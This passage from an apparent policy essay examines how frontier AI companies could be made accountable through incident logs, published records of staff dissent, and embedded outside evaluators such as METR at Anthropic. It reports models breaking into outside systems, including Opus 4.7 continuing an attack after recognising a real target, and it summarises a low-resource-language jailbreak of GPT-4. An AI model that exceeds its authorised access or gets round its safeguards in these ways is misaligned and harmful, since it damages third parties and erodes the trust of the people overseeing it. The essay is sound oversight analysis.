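These systems have produced almost no public figures. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, its online record of such reports, listed none in August 2026. The law requires the summary to combine incidents and remove names, and it covers only incidents that meet the definition. If companies filed nothing else, the summary could report zero critical incidents for a year in which models from three leading companies broke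 into outside systems. New York's law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the state will have nothing to count before then.

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a state portal that also lets members of the public file reports confidentially, so a victim like Hugging Face could in principle report an incident that the developer had missed or ignored. This works only if the victim notices the incident and can tell which company's model was responsible. Hugging Face couldn't identify the company at first, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the incidents.

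The rules may soon get stricter. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's leaders have called for a stronger SB 53, and Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, reported that the governor told state agencies in September to develop safety regulations. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out the law, want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Better reports would help officials respond, but the public would still depend on what companies choose to publish. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states share the confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators, which would let more officials see them but not the public.

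A public rule would fill much of the gap. If a company's model gains access to an outsider's systems without permission, the company would publish the six parts of an entry within, say, 30 days, whether or not the model was taking a test. It could withhold the victim's name if the victim asked. Outsiders could check at least some entries against victims' accounts, and a victim, a testing partner or an employee could expose a company that stayed silent.

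### What logs and open weights each miss

A model's weights don't show that staff saw a warning in May, that someone let a test continue in June, or that a contractor left an internet connection open. Publishing the weights of every product would also have left out the prototype that did most of the damage, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

Weights are better than incident logs for finding out how a model tends to behave. Anthropic's log shows that Opus 4.7 continued its attack in all four runs after recognising that the target was real, but not how often it would do so in other situations or whether a clearer instruction would have stopped it. Anthropic warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. With the weights, outside researchers could build a sealed copy of the test, run it thousands of times with different instructions, and publish the results.

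Outsiders can also find failures that nobody at the company thought to look for. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong and colleagues (2023) translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. By trying several of these languages for each request, they got GPT-4 to give harmful help for 79% of the requests. A company that tested its safeguards mainly in English could have kept an honest log for years without recording this failure. The researchers needed only ordinary access to the model, so outsiders don't always need the weights. However, OpenAI could have cut off that access.

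A developer that releases its model's weights can't monitor copies that run on other people's machines, so it may learn of a failure in one of them only if a user or a victim gets in touch. Its incident log could therefore be short even if its staff were careful and wanted to report everything.

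## Records of internal dissent

An incident log might show that staff let a test continue after an alert, as OpenAI's staff did in June 2026, but it usually won't show whether anyone argued for stopping it. A dissent record would show this, because it covers objections from anyone whose job includes advising on the decision, voting on it or carrying it out, such as the imaginary company's head of testing, who had four days for her tests instead of ten.

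A dissent record collects ordinary objections from people who lose the argument and stay. Whistleblowing is different because it alleges wrongdoing. The head of testing accused nobody, since a company is allowed to decide that four days is enough. In a leak, someone passes on information without permission and chooses what to include. A resignation shows that a person felt strongly, but it usually comes after the decision and may have several causes.

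### What outsiders can learn from an objection

On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in the cold. NASA officials challenged the advice, and the engineers' managers overruled them. The presidential commission on the accident found that the people who made the final decision to launch had not known about the engineers' objection. An inspector with full access to the rocket might have found the weak seal, but would not have learned that engineers who understood the seal had given a warning, or that the warning had not reached the people who made the final decision.

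The date of an objection matters because many people remember having had doubts once something has gone wrong. The reply matters too, because specialists often want more time and a good chief executive will sometimes overrule them. If the head of testing asks for a delay, it is reasonable to answer that the remaining tests cover abilities the model lacks, but not that the launch event is already booked.

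An objection can also show outsiders where to look. If a biologist complains that the company skipped a test, outsiders with the weights could run it themselves. Without the weights, they would know only that an informed person was worried, which is still more than they would learn from a system card that didn't mention the missing test.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best evidence on how people dissent when they expect outsiders to read their objections comes from the committee of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, that sets interest rates. Staff had taped the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open, members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later the new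 ones too, after a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said when they expected publication.

Alan Greenspan, the Fed chairman, had warned Congress that the public record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". *The cost of central bank transparency*, by Meade and Stasavage, tests this using records of meetings from 1989 to 1997. Greenspan would propose an interest rate, and the other members would give their views before voting. Members disagreed aloud with his proposals less often after 1993, even after allowing for the state of the economy and the Fed's inflation forecasts, but their voting didn't change. Since the Fed had always published the votes, this suggests that the transcripts were responsible for the drop in spoken disagreement.

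*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) estimates the size of the change using meetings from 1970 to 2008. The committee consists of governors, who work in Washington, and the presidents of regional banks. Before 1993, governors disagreed with the chairman about 29% of the time. After that, the average governor's rate of disagreement fell by about 10 percentage points and the average regional president's by about 4.

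Publicity might also do some good. In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2017), Hansen, McMahon and Prat looked for two effects. One is discipline, where people prepare better because outsiders will judge their work. The other is conformity, where people avoid standing out because being wrong alone is more embarrassing than being wrong with everyone else. Both effects should be strongest among newcomers, whose reputations are least settled, so the researchers compared how newer and more experienced members changed in the four years after October 1993. They separated the opening discussion of the economy, for which members prepare, from the less scripted argument about policy that follows.

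Hansen and colleagues found both effects. In the discussion of the economy, newcomers' use of numbers rose by about half, compared with members who had 20 more years at the Fed, and they raised a wider range of topics. In the policy discussion, by the same comparison, their questions fell by about half and their statements by about a third. They also kept to fewer topics and became slightly more likely to go along with Greenspan. The result on numbers is less secure than the others. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the test with a made-up change in October 1990, they found a difference of similar size, though it was not statistically significant.

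After 1993, other members, including Greenspan, also became more likely to take up topics newcomers had raised. Hansen and colleagues conclude that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity. That may be right, but newcomers can still withhold objections even when the committee takes up their topics.

Gardner and Woolley (2017) are less worried in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*. They counted sentences containing words associated with reasoning, such as terms for evidence and causes, in transcripts from 1978 to 2007. The share rose from 14.3% before publication to 18.6% afterward, but the rise had begun when Greenspan became chairman in 1987. Publication had no significant effect once they controlled for the chairman and several other factors. They also note that members had seldom disagreed with Greenspan even before 1993, so the fall that Meade and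 Stasavage found was small.

Iaryczower and colleagues also estimate that publicity made members' recommendations correct more often, mainly because members held back their personal leanings to look competent. This estimate is weaker evidence than the simple fall in disagreement because it relies on a detailed model of what members knew and wanted.

Publication seems to have reduced spoken dissent at the Fed without clearly making its decisions worse. People who care only about the decisions might accept that, but it is more of a problem for people who want to read the objections, because members stopped making the objections that a dissent record is supposed to capture.

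Some of the dissent may have moved to private discussions before the meetings. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) argues that officials who want to look competent will settle their differences privately before a recorded meeting. Greenspan had predicted this too. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, wrote that the governors' gathering the day before the committee met was "a much truer give-and-take" than the committee meeting itself.

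The votes also understate how much members disagreed. According to *The FOMC* (Meade, 2005), 11.8% of voting members spoke against Greenspan's proposed interest rate between 1989 and 1997, but only 7.5% dissented in the official vote. (The article originally put the first figure at 28%, which Meade later corrected.) Officials without a vote that year spoke against it more often, at 19.3%. Over the longer period that Iaryczower and colleagues studied, 22% of spoken recommendations differed from the final decision, compared with 7% of votes.

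### Directors who vote against management

Since 2004, China has required listed companies to disclose how their independent directors vote, including who dissented and why. In *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, Jiang, Wan and Zhao found 859 proposals between 2004 and 2012 on which at least one independent director voted against or abstained. This happened at only about 0.6% of board meetings, usually with a single dissenter, and it rarely stopped a proposal. But outsiders evidently found the disclosures informative, since share prices fell by an average of 2.6% around the news, banks became less willing to lend, and regulators took more enforcement action.

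Directors who dissented probably had good reason to. Dissent was more common at companies that were owed large sums by related businesses, which can be a sign that a controlling shareholder is taking money out. Enron's directors approved this kind of dealing with little scrutiny.

Younger Chinese directors dissented more than older ones on the same board, whereas the Fed's newcomers had become more cautious. A likely reason is that dissent helped the directors' careers. Those who dissented went on to gain more seats on other boards, and regulators were less likely to punish them if their company had broken the rules. Directors in their first term, who needed management's support to be reappointed, dissented less than those in their second and final term. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties*, a later study of Chinese boards, found that directors also opposed management more often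 after regulators had punished someone in their network for negligence.

Most safety researchers at AI companies are in a position closer to the first-term director's. The company decides their pay, promotions and access to computing power, and no regulator will punish them for keeping quiet. A dissent record would work better if staff expected some penalty for staying silent, or at least no penalty for speaking up.

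American companies don't have to publish directors' votes. A listed company must disclose a disagreement only if a director resigns or refuses to stand again because of it. It then has to describe the dispute and file any letter the director wrote about it. If a director objects but stays, outsiders normally hear nothing. *Boardroom Brawls*, Agrawal and Chen's study of boardroom disputes at American companies, found that share prices tended to fall when a dispute became public. The disclosure rule didn't apply when one of the directors appointed by Anthropic's trust resigned in May 2026, because Anthropic was still a private company.

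### How the nuclear regulator handles disagreement

The American Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, has had a formal procedure for staff objections for more than 40 years. It calls them differing professional opinions. The procedure works roughly as follows:

1. An employee who disagrees with a technical decision first tries to settle the matter with managers.
2. If that fails, the employee submits a written statement of the agency's position, the objection, and what might happen if the agency ignores it.
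3. A small panel that took no part in the decision reviews the case. The employee can propose people for one of the seats.
4. A senior manager reads the panel's report and gives the employee a written decision, which the employee can appeal.
5. The agency publishes a short summary of the outcome. If the employee wishes, it can also publish the file, after removing sensitive details.

In 2013 Michael Peck, the agency's former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this procedure to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner showed it could withstand an earthquake on newly studied faults nearby. The panel disagreed. The Associated Press reported his objection in August 2014, while his appeal was pending. The agency rejected the appeal in September and released the file, so other engineers could read both the objection and the reply.

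Peck lost, but the procedure still did most of what a dissent record should do. He didn't have to allege wrongdoing, resign or leak anything himself, and his managers couldn't ignore him. An AI company could copy most of the steps but would have to work much faster, since the nuclear agency took more than a year over Peck's case and an AI company may have days before a release. Another difference is that the agency's staff have fairly secure federal jobs and don't own shares in the reactors.

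### What AI companies' staff have been able to say

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements suppressed the kind of criticism a dissent record would disclose. They barred former employees from criticizing the company and from revealing that the agreements existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign, although he said the equity he stood to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth. When Vox reported the terms, Sam Altman said he hadn't known that OpenAI could cancel equity people had already earned. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel it. OpenAI wrote to former employees to release them from the agreements.

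Anthropic had used similar terms on a smaller scale. In July 2024 one of its co-founders acknowledged that some severance agreements had included a promise not to criticise the company. He said the company was removing such terms and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns.

Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI, also in May 2024, is probably the best-known dissent at any AI company. He wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time. Altman replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do. Outsiders learned that a well-informed person was very unhappy, but they learned little about which decisions he had opposed, when, or how his objections were answered. Leike joined Anthropic the same month, so at least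 one company was willing to hire a prominent objector.

Outsiders know even less about objections that stay inside a company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo criticising its security and shared it with members of the board. He says OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal in April 2024. OpenAI says his security concerns did not lead to his departure. Dated copies of the memo and any company reply would show whether anyone had answered him, though not why he lost his job.

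In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI, and the four who were still there all signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection wasn't enough because it focuses on illegal activity, and much of what worried them was legal. They asked companies to do four things:

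- stop using agreements that prevent criticism about risks
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- support a culture of open criticism
- not retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed

The letter asked for freedom to object, but not for companies to publish the objections or their replies. A company could meet all four requests without disclosing how often its experts disagreed with a release.

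OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and Anthropic's scaling policy has promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of it. Some of what the letter asked for is now also law in California. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly.

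So California already requires something close to a dissent record, in which an employee objects in writing, the company replies and board members read the record. But the requirement covers few people and only severe dangers, and the public doesn't see the records. The head of testing who wanted six more days probably couldn't use this process unless she thought the release was seriously dangerous.

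No frontier AI company appears to publish a dissent record. Anthropic came closest in October 2025, when it released a trial report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, along with a critique from an internal team assigned to find the report's weaknesses. The team broadly accepted the conclusion but criticised parts of the argument. The critique was useful, but Anthropic had requested it, so outsiders still couldn't tell whether anyone had objected unprompted.

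### Who should read the record, and when

A company that wanted to publish dissent would have several designs to choose from.

| Design | What outsiders would learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Names and full text, at once | Who objected, why, and what the company replied | Staff have the most reason to keep quiet, and the text may reveal security details |
| Names and full text, after a delay | The same, but too late to influence the release | Staff still expect colleagues and future employers to read it |
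| Full text without names | Why people objected and what the company replied | In a small team, colleagues can guess who wrote it |
| Counts only | How often people objected | Readers can't tell a serious objection from a trivial one |
| Full record, shown only to an auditor | Whether the company's public summary is accurate | The public has to trust the auditor |

The usual objection to publishing records of dissent is Greenspan's, that people who expect an audience will stop disagreeing or will disagree somewhere else. The Fed's experience partly supports him, even though it waits five years to publish. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, a laboratory study by Fehrler and Hughes that compared three levels of transparency, also found evidence of conformity. Gardner and Woolley think five years was enough to protect the Fed's discussions, and note that the Bank of England chose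 eight. An AI company couldn't wait that long, because readers in 2026 would gain little from objections to a model from 2021. If it waited only six months or a year, it might well have replaced the model by then, but the objector would probably still work there.

Leaving out names gives dissenters limited protection. If 12 people review a release and only one is a biologist, the other 11 will know who complained about the virus tests. Publishing only the number of dissents would protect the biologist better, but the counts need to show which way people disagreed, because some objectors at an AI company will think a release is too slow rather than too fast. Calomiris (2020) reports that 78% of regional presidents' dissents at the Federal Reserve favoured tighter policy, compared with 28% of governors' dissents, so a single total would have combined opposite complaints.

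The internal record should probably be separate from what the company publishes. Everyone whose approval a release needs would write "agree" or "disagree", with reasons, before the meeting. Someone who wanted to hide a doubt would have to sign a false statement, which is harder than saying nothing. Directors would see the full record, with names, before the release. About six months later, the company would publish a summary giving the number of objections in each direction, their subjects and the company's answers. An objector could ask for the full text to be published, as objectors at the nuclear regulator can, and an auditor could compare the summary with the full record.

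The company's lawyers might resist recording dissent more than its scientists would. After an accident, a court would first want to see any signed warning from the head of testing, so lawyers would advise staff to raise doubts by telephone rather than in writing. A law could help by making written opinions compulsory, so that having no file would look worse in court than having an awkward one. Voluntary records are more likely to contain mostly mild objections that the company can easily answer.

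Outsiders could test for this with an anonymous staff survey. Suppose 12 people have to approve each of six releases in a year, and the company reports five objections among the 72 opinions, or about 7%. If the same people say in the survey that they disagreed 16 times, or 22%, the record leaves out about two-thirds of the disagreement, much as the Fed's votes did. The survey matters even more if the company reports no objections. Twelve specialists are unlikely to agree about six releases in a row, so a blank record probably means they didn't feel free to object or nobody recorded their objections.

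## Outside auditors and evaluators with inside access

Someone with access to a company's internal files could tell whether an empty dissent record meant that everyone had agreed or that nobody had written down their objections. A company can't open those files to the public without exposing trade secrets and security details. But it could let a few trusted outsiders read them and publish their conclusions.

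Outside auditors and evaluators with inside access could check all five records against the originals. Readers would then have to decide how far to trust the outsiders' conclusion, since they would not see most of the evidence for it.

### Auditing controls and evaluating models

An auditor of controls checks whether a company follows its own procedures, while an evaluator of models finds out what a model can do and how it behaves. People often use "auditor" and "evaluator" interchangeably.

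At the imaginary company, no model may be released without the safety lead's signature. An auditor would list the year's releases, say 20 of them, and look for a signature dated before each one. If one signature came a day late, the auditor would report an exception and ask why. An evaluator would test one of the 20 models and might never see the signature. The company could pass the audit with a dangerous model if the safety lead had signed after careless tests, and an unsigned model could still do well in the evaluation.

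Auditors need a clear standard to audit against. They can easily check dates and signatures, but a rule that requires "adequate" safeguards leaves them to decide what is adequate. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing AI companies before the science is ready. She says that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Until such methods exist, an auditor who certifies that a company has this risk under control is mostly giving an opinion, and she would rather see the evidence published so that others can argue with it. Cotra works at METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, though she was writing for herself. Her employer stands to gain from demand for outside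 evaluators, so her caution deserves some extra weight.

### What Anthropic agreed to in October 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, and said that Anthropic would start without waiting for the others. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun with a team from METR.

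According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six people from METR, a third-party evaluator, can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic gave them computers and desks.

Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything behind them, because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. It wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. It wrote that evaluators should be experts and shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessments, though it accepts free use of the models.

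Anthropic also named SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Accenture meets the independence condition less clearly than METR does. It is much too large to depend on Anthropic, but since December 2025 the two companies have had a joint business that helps other firms adopt Claude. A harsh evaluation of Claude would be awkward for that business.

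Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can remove material from what METR publishes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes this as a right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. In the two reports that METR published in November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. Readers can then see that something was left out, which they usually can't in a document that a company writes about itself.

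A month before the terms came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check, because it had too few staff for the job and wasn't really independent. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to step aside. Gyges also objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

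The last objection is the most serious. A bank can't expel its supervisors, and they can fine it or order changes. METR can only publish, and Anthropic could end its access. Doing so after a critical report would bring considerable bad publicity, which gives METR some protection. But an evaluator that wanted to keep its access could soften a few sentences without anyone outside noticing.

Legal powers don't guarantee a good result either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve, about three times as many as similar banks. Depositors had not seen them because the rules keep such warnings confidential. METR, which has far less power than a bank supervisor, is much freer to publish its views.

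### METR's assessment of November 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. If each model helps build the next one sooner, everyone has less time to test them. The answer also matters for Anthropic's scaling policy, which sets one of its thresholds at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress.

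The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked from 12 August to 29 October on how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, training, headcount and the use of AI. Most of this took place before Anthropic announced employee-like access, so it wasn't a full trial of the October terms. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests but gave METR more than METR had expected. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

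Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The published part of the case rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

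METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to redact confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. As Brinsa notes, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

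The missing evidence matters because a reader with only the published figures can't tell whether Anthropic has reached its own threshold. Suppose the effects of AI and the other causes simply add up, so that the 80% figure is AI's share of the increase in pace. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one, just short of doubling it. If the true pace is three times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to 2.6 times, well past doubling. If the true pace is 1.3 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to only about 1.24 times.

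METR could say more because it had read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company's periodic account of the dangers its models pose. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

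Neither version was false, but most readers of the public one would have thought Anthropic was further from the threshold than it believed it was, and no outsider could have corrected them without seeing the private one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

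### How much to believe a conclusion without its evidence

Suppose a company claims that a certain risk is low, and readers give this a 50% chance of being true. An honest evaluator who sees all the evidence would endorse the claim 90% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. If readers are certain that the evaluator is honest, an endorsement raises their confidence to 90%.

Now suppose readers think there is a 30% chance that the evaluator is captive, meaning that it would endorse whatever the company said. They would then expect it to endorse 93% of true claims and 37% of false ones, so an endorsement would raise their confidence only to 72%. If the evaluator never made an honest mistake, their confidence would still rise only to 77%, while removing the doubt about its independence would bring it back to 90%. If experts could see the evidence themselves, they could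 judge the claim directly and would care much less about whether the evaluator was independent.

Each time an evaluator publicly disagrees with a company, its later endorsements become more believable, because a captive evaluator never contradicts the company. METR has disagreed with Anthropic several times, including in its November finding that Anthropic may have crossed its warning threshold. A better example is an earlier review, from May 2026, in which METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that there was very little risk of its models automating research in a way that led to catastrophe. METR wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its own staff about how they used the model, and had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results.

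METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion anyway, because evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests, supported it. Based on the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. A reader who learned only that METR endorsed the conclusion would have missed the review's most useful finding, that the published argument for it was poor.

METR's headline finding in November says less about its independence. Amodei had been arguing since September that AI was speeding up its own development, and Anthropic said afterwards that it broadly agreed with the report. On the other hand, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. People who change their minds after seeing the evidence are more believable than people who find what they were looking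 for. (RSI, in Mowshowitz's title, is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

Outsiders can check a little of the November report. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the release of Mythos, and then returned to its old rate. The unreleased models' scores make that argument hard to defend. The public evidence therefore supports a weaker conclusion than METR's, and outsiders who accept METR's conclusion are relying on METR for evidence they can't check.

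METR has also been able to judge what Anthropic leaves out. It reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in October 2025 using drafts with and without the redactions. In March 2026, it read the full report on the same risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026). This is valuable because a company's reason for a redaction usually sounds reasonable, and only someone who has read the deleted passage can tell whether the reason applies. But METR did not make this kind of assessment for the February risk report, although Anthropic gave it material left out of the public version, including an internal review of the report and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster research.

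A second evaluator would help. In the example above, if another evaluator with the same 30% chance of being captive read the same files and agreed, readers' confidence would rise from 72% to 86%. This assumes that one evaluator being captive doesn't make the other more likely to be, which is doubtful if the company picked both. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's arrangement with METR that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Her point is a good one, though Hugging Face would benefit if customers came to expect repeatable tests, because anyone can download and test the models it hosts.

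### Parliament asks for the full report

A government might be a suitable second reader, since it can keep secrets and doesn't compete with AI companies. On 27 November a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for METR's report without the redactions. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused a week later. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. White added, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

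The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. He accepted the case against publication but pointed out that it did not justify refusing a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne has the stronger argument. Anthropic says it worries that rivals will learn something, but a few members of parliament reading a document in a locked room are unlikely to tell them. Anthropic could reply that committees leak, and that agreeing to one parliament's request will bring requests from a dozen others. But the company let six people from METR see much more than this one report. The real difference may be that Anthropic chose METR. Mowshowitz, who praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all, thinks the American Congress should want the full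 report too, and should subpoena it.

### Access at other companies

METR says on its website that it has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. In a progress report, METR (2025) described its November 2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before the model's release. It also planned to assess each company as a whole, rather than one model at a time, and to combine the results into a public account of the industry. METR called its access at Anthropic in 2026 unprecedented, so its work at other companies has presumably involved less access.

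Companies can also turn evaluators away. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Five weeks later, the company announced its agreement with METR. Anthropic may have had good reasons for both decisions, and White wrote warmly of its work with AISI in a December letter. But as long as access is voluntary, a company can decide who examines its models, which models they examine and when.

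The case for inside access is strongest where a company's own staff have already seen a problem. In September The New York Times reported, citing company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI would probably not have published those emails, but an embedded evaluator with access to the same mailing lists might have read them in time to ask what the company was doing about the concerns.

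### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. The accord fits on two pages, one of them for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

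1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

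This resembles how large companies already oversee their accounts. It is mostly a plan for auditing controls, so METR's November assessment, which measured how fast a company was moving, would not satisfy the third item by itself.

The accord had no dates until the White House published some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company has agreed to do.

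| Deadline | Commitment | What the public is due to see |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Nothing specified |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Nothing specified |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Nothing specified |
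| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Nothing specified |

The auditors have no deadline, and nothing on the list requires a company to publish the auditors' findings or names. Under the accord, they report to the board committee.

Nobody can enforce the accord itself. It creates no new legal requirements, and the White House announced no penalties for breaking it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding". A company that falsely told investors it had hired an independent auditor could still face a lawsuit, but quietly hiring a friendly auditor would break no law.

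Critics disagree about whether better auditing would be enough. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the harm. He has no obvious financial stake in the answer, but some others who comment on audits do. Brinsa, who complained that readers of METR's report had received the verdict without the evidence, is a consultant who writes about AI for business readers. Evaluators and consulting firms would gain work from a stricter rule. This doesn't make their criticisms wrong, but people who sell assessments are likely to conclude that companies need more of them.

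### How often company auditors report weak controls

Since 2004, US law has required large listed companies to report each year on whether their controls over financial reporting work, and to have their outside auditor give an opinion on those controls. This requirement is the closest thing to a long trial of the accord's third layer.

Sarah Rice and David Weber tested the system in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2012) by studying companies that later corrected their accounts because of errors traceable to weak controls. Only about a third had disclosed the weaknesses while the errors were happening. That share fell over the years they studied, so experience with the rules did not seem to improve disclosure.

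The study covers only companies where serious errors later came to light. When these companies' controls were weak enough to let such errors through, readers usually got no warning, even though an outside auditor had examined the controls and could be sued. This doesn't mean that two-thirds of all clean reports are false, since most companies with clean reports may well have sound controls.

Companies were less likely to disclose existing weaknesses if they were larger, needed to raise money, or paid their auditor more for other services. They were more likely to disclose them if their auditor put in more effort or if they had recently changed auditors. Frontier AI companies are large and raise enormous sums, so on this evidence they would tend not to report a weakness. Their auditors will also have a harder job than accountants, who have detailed standards and can check whether the cash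 is in the bank. AI auditing has hardly any agreed standards and few past failures to learn from.

### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires its more polluting plants to hire an outside auditor who measures their emissions and reports to the regulator. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor, so auditors who reported high readings could expect to lose the client.

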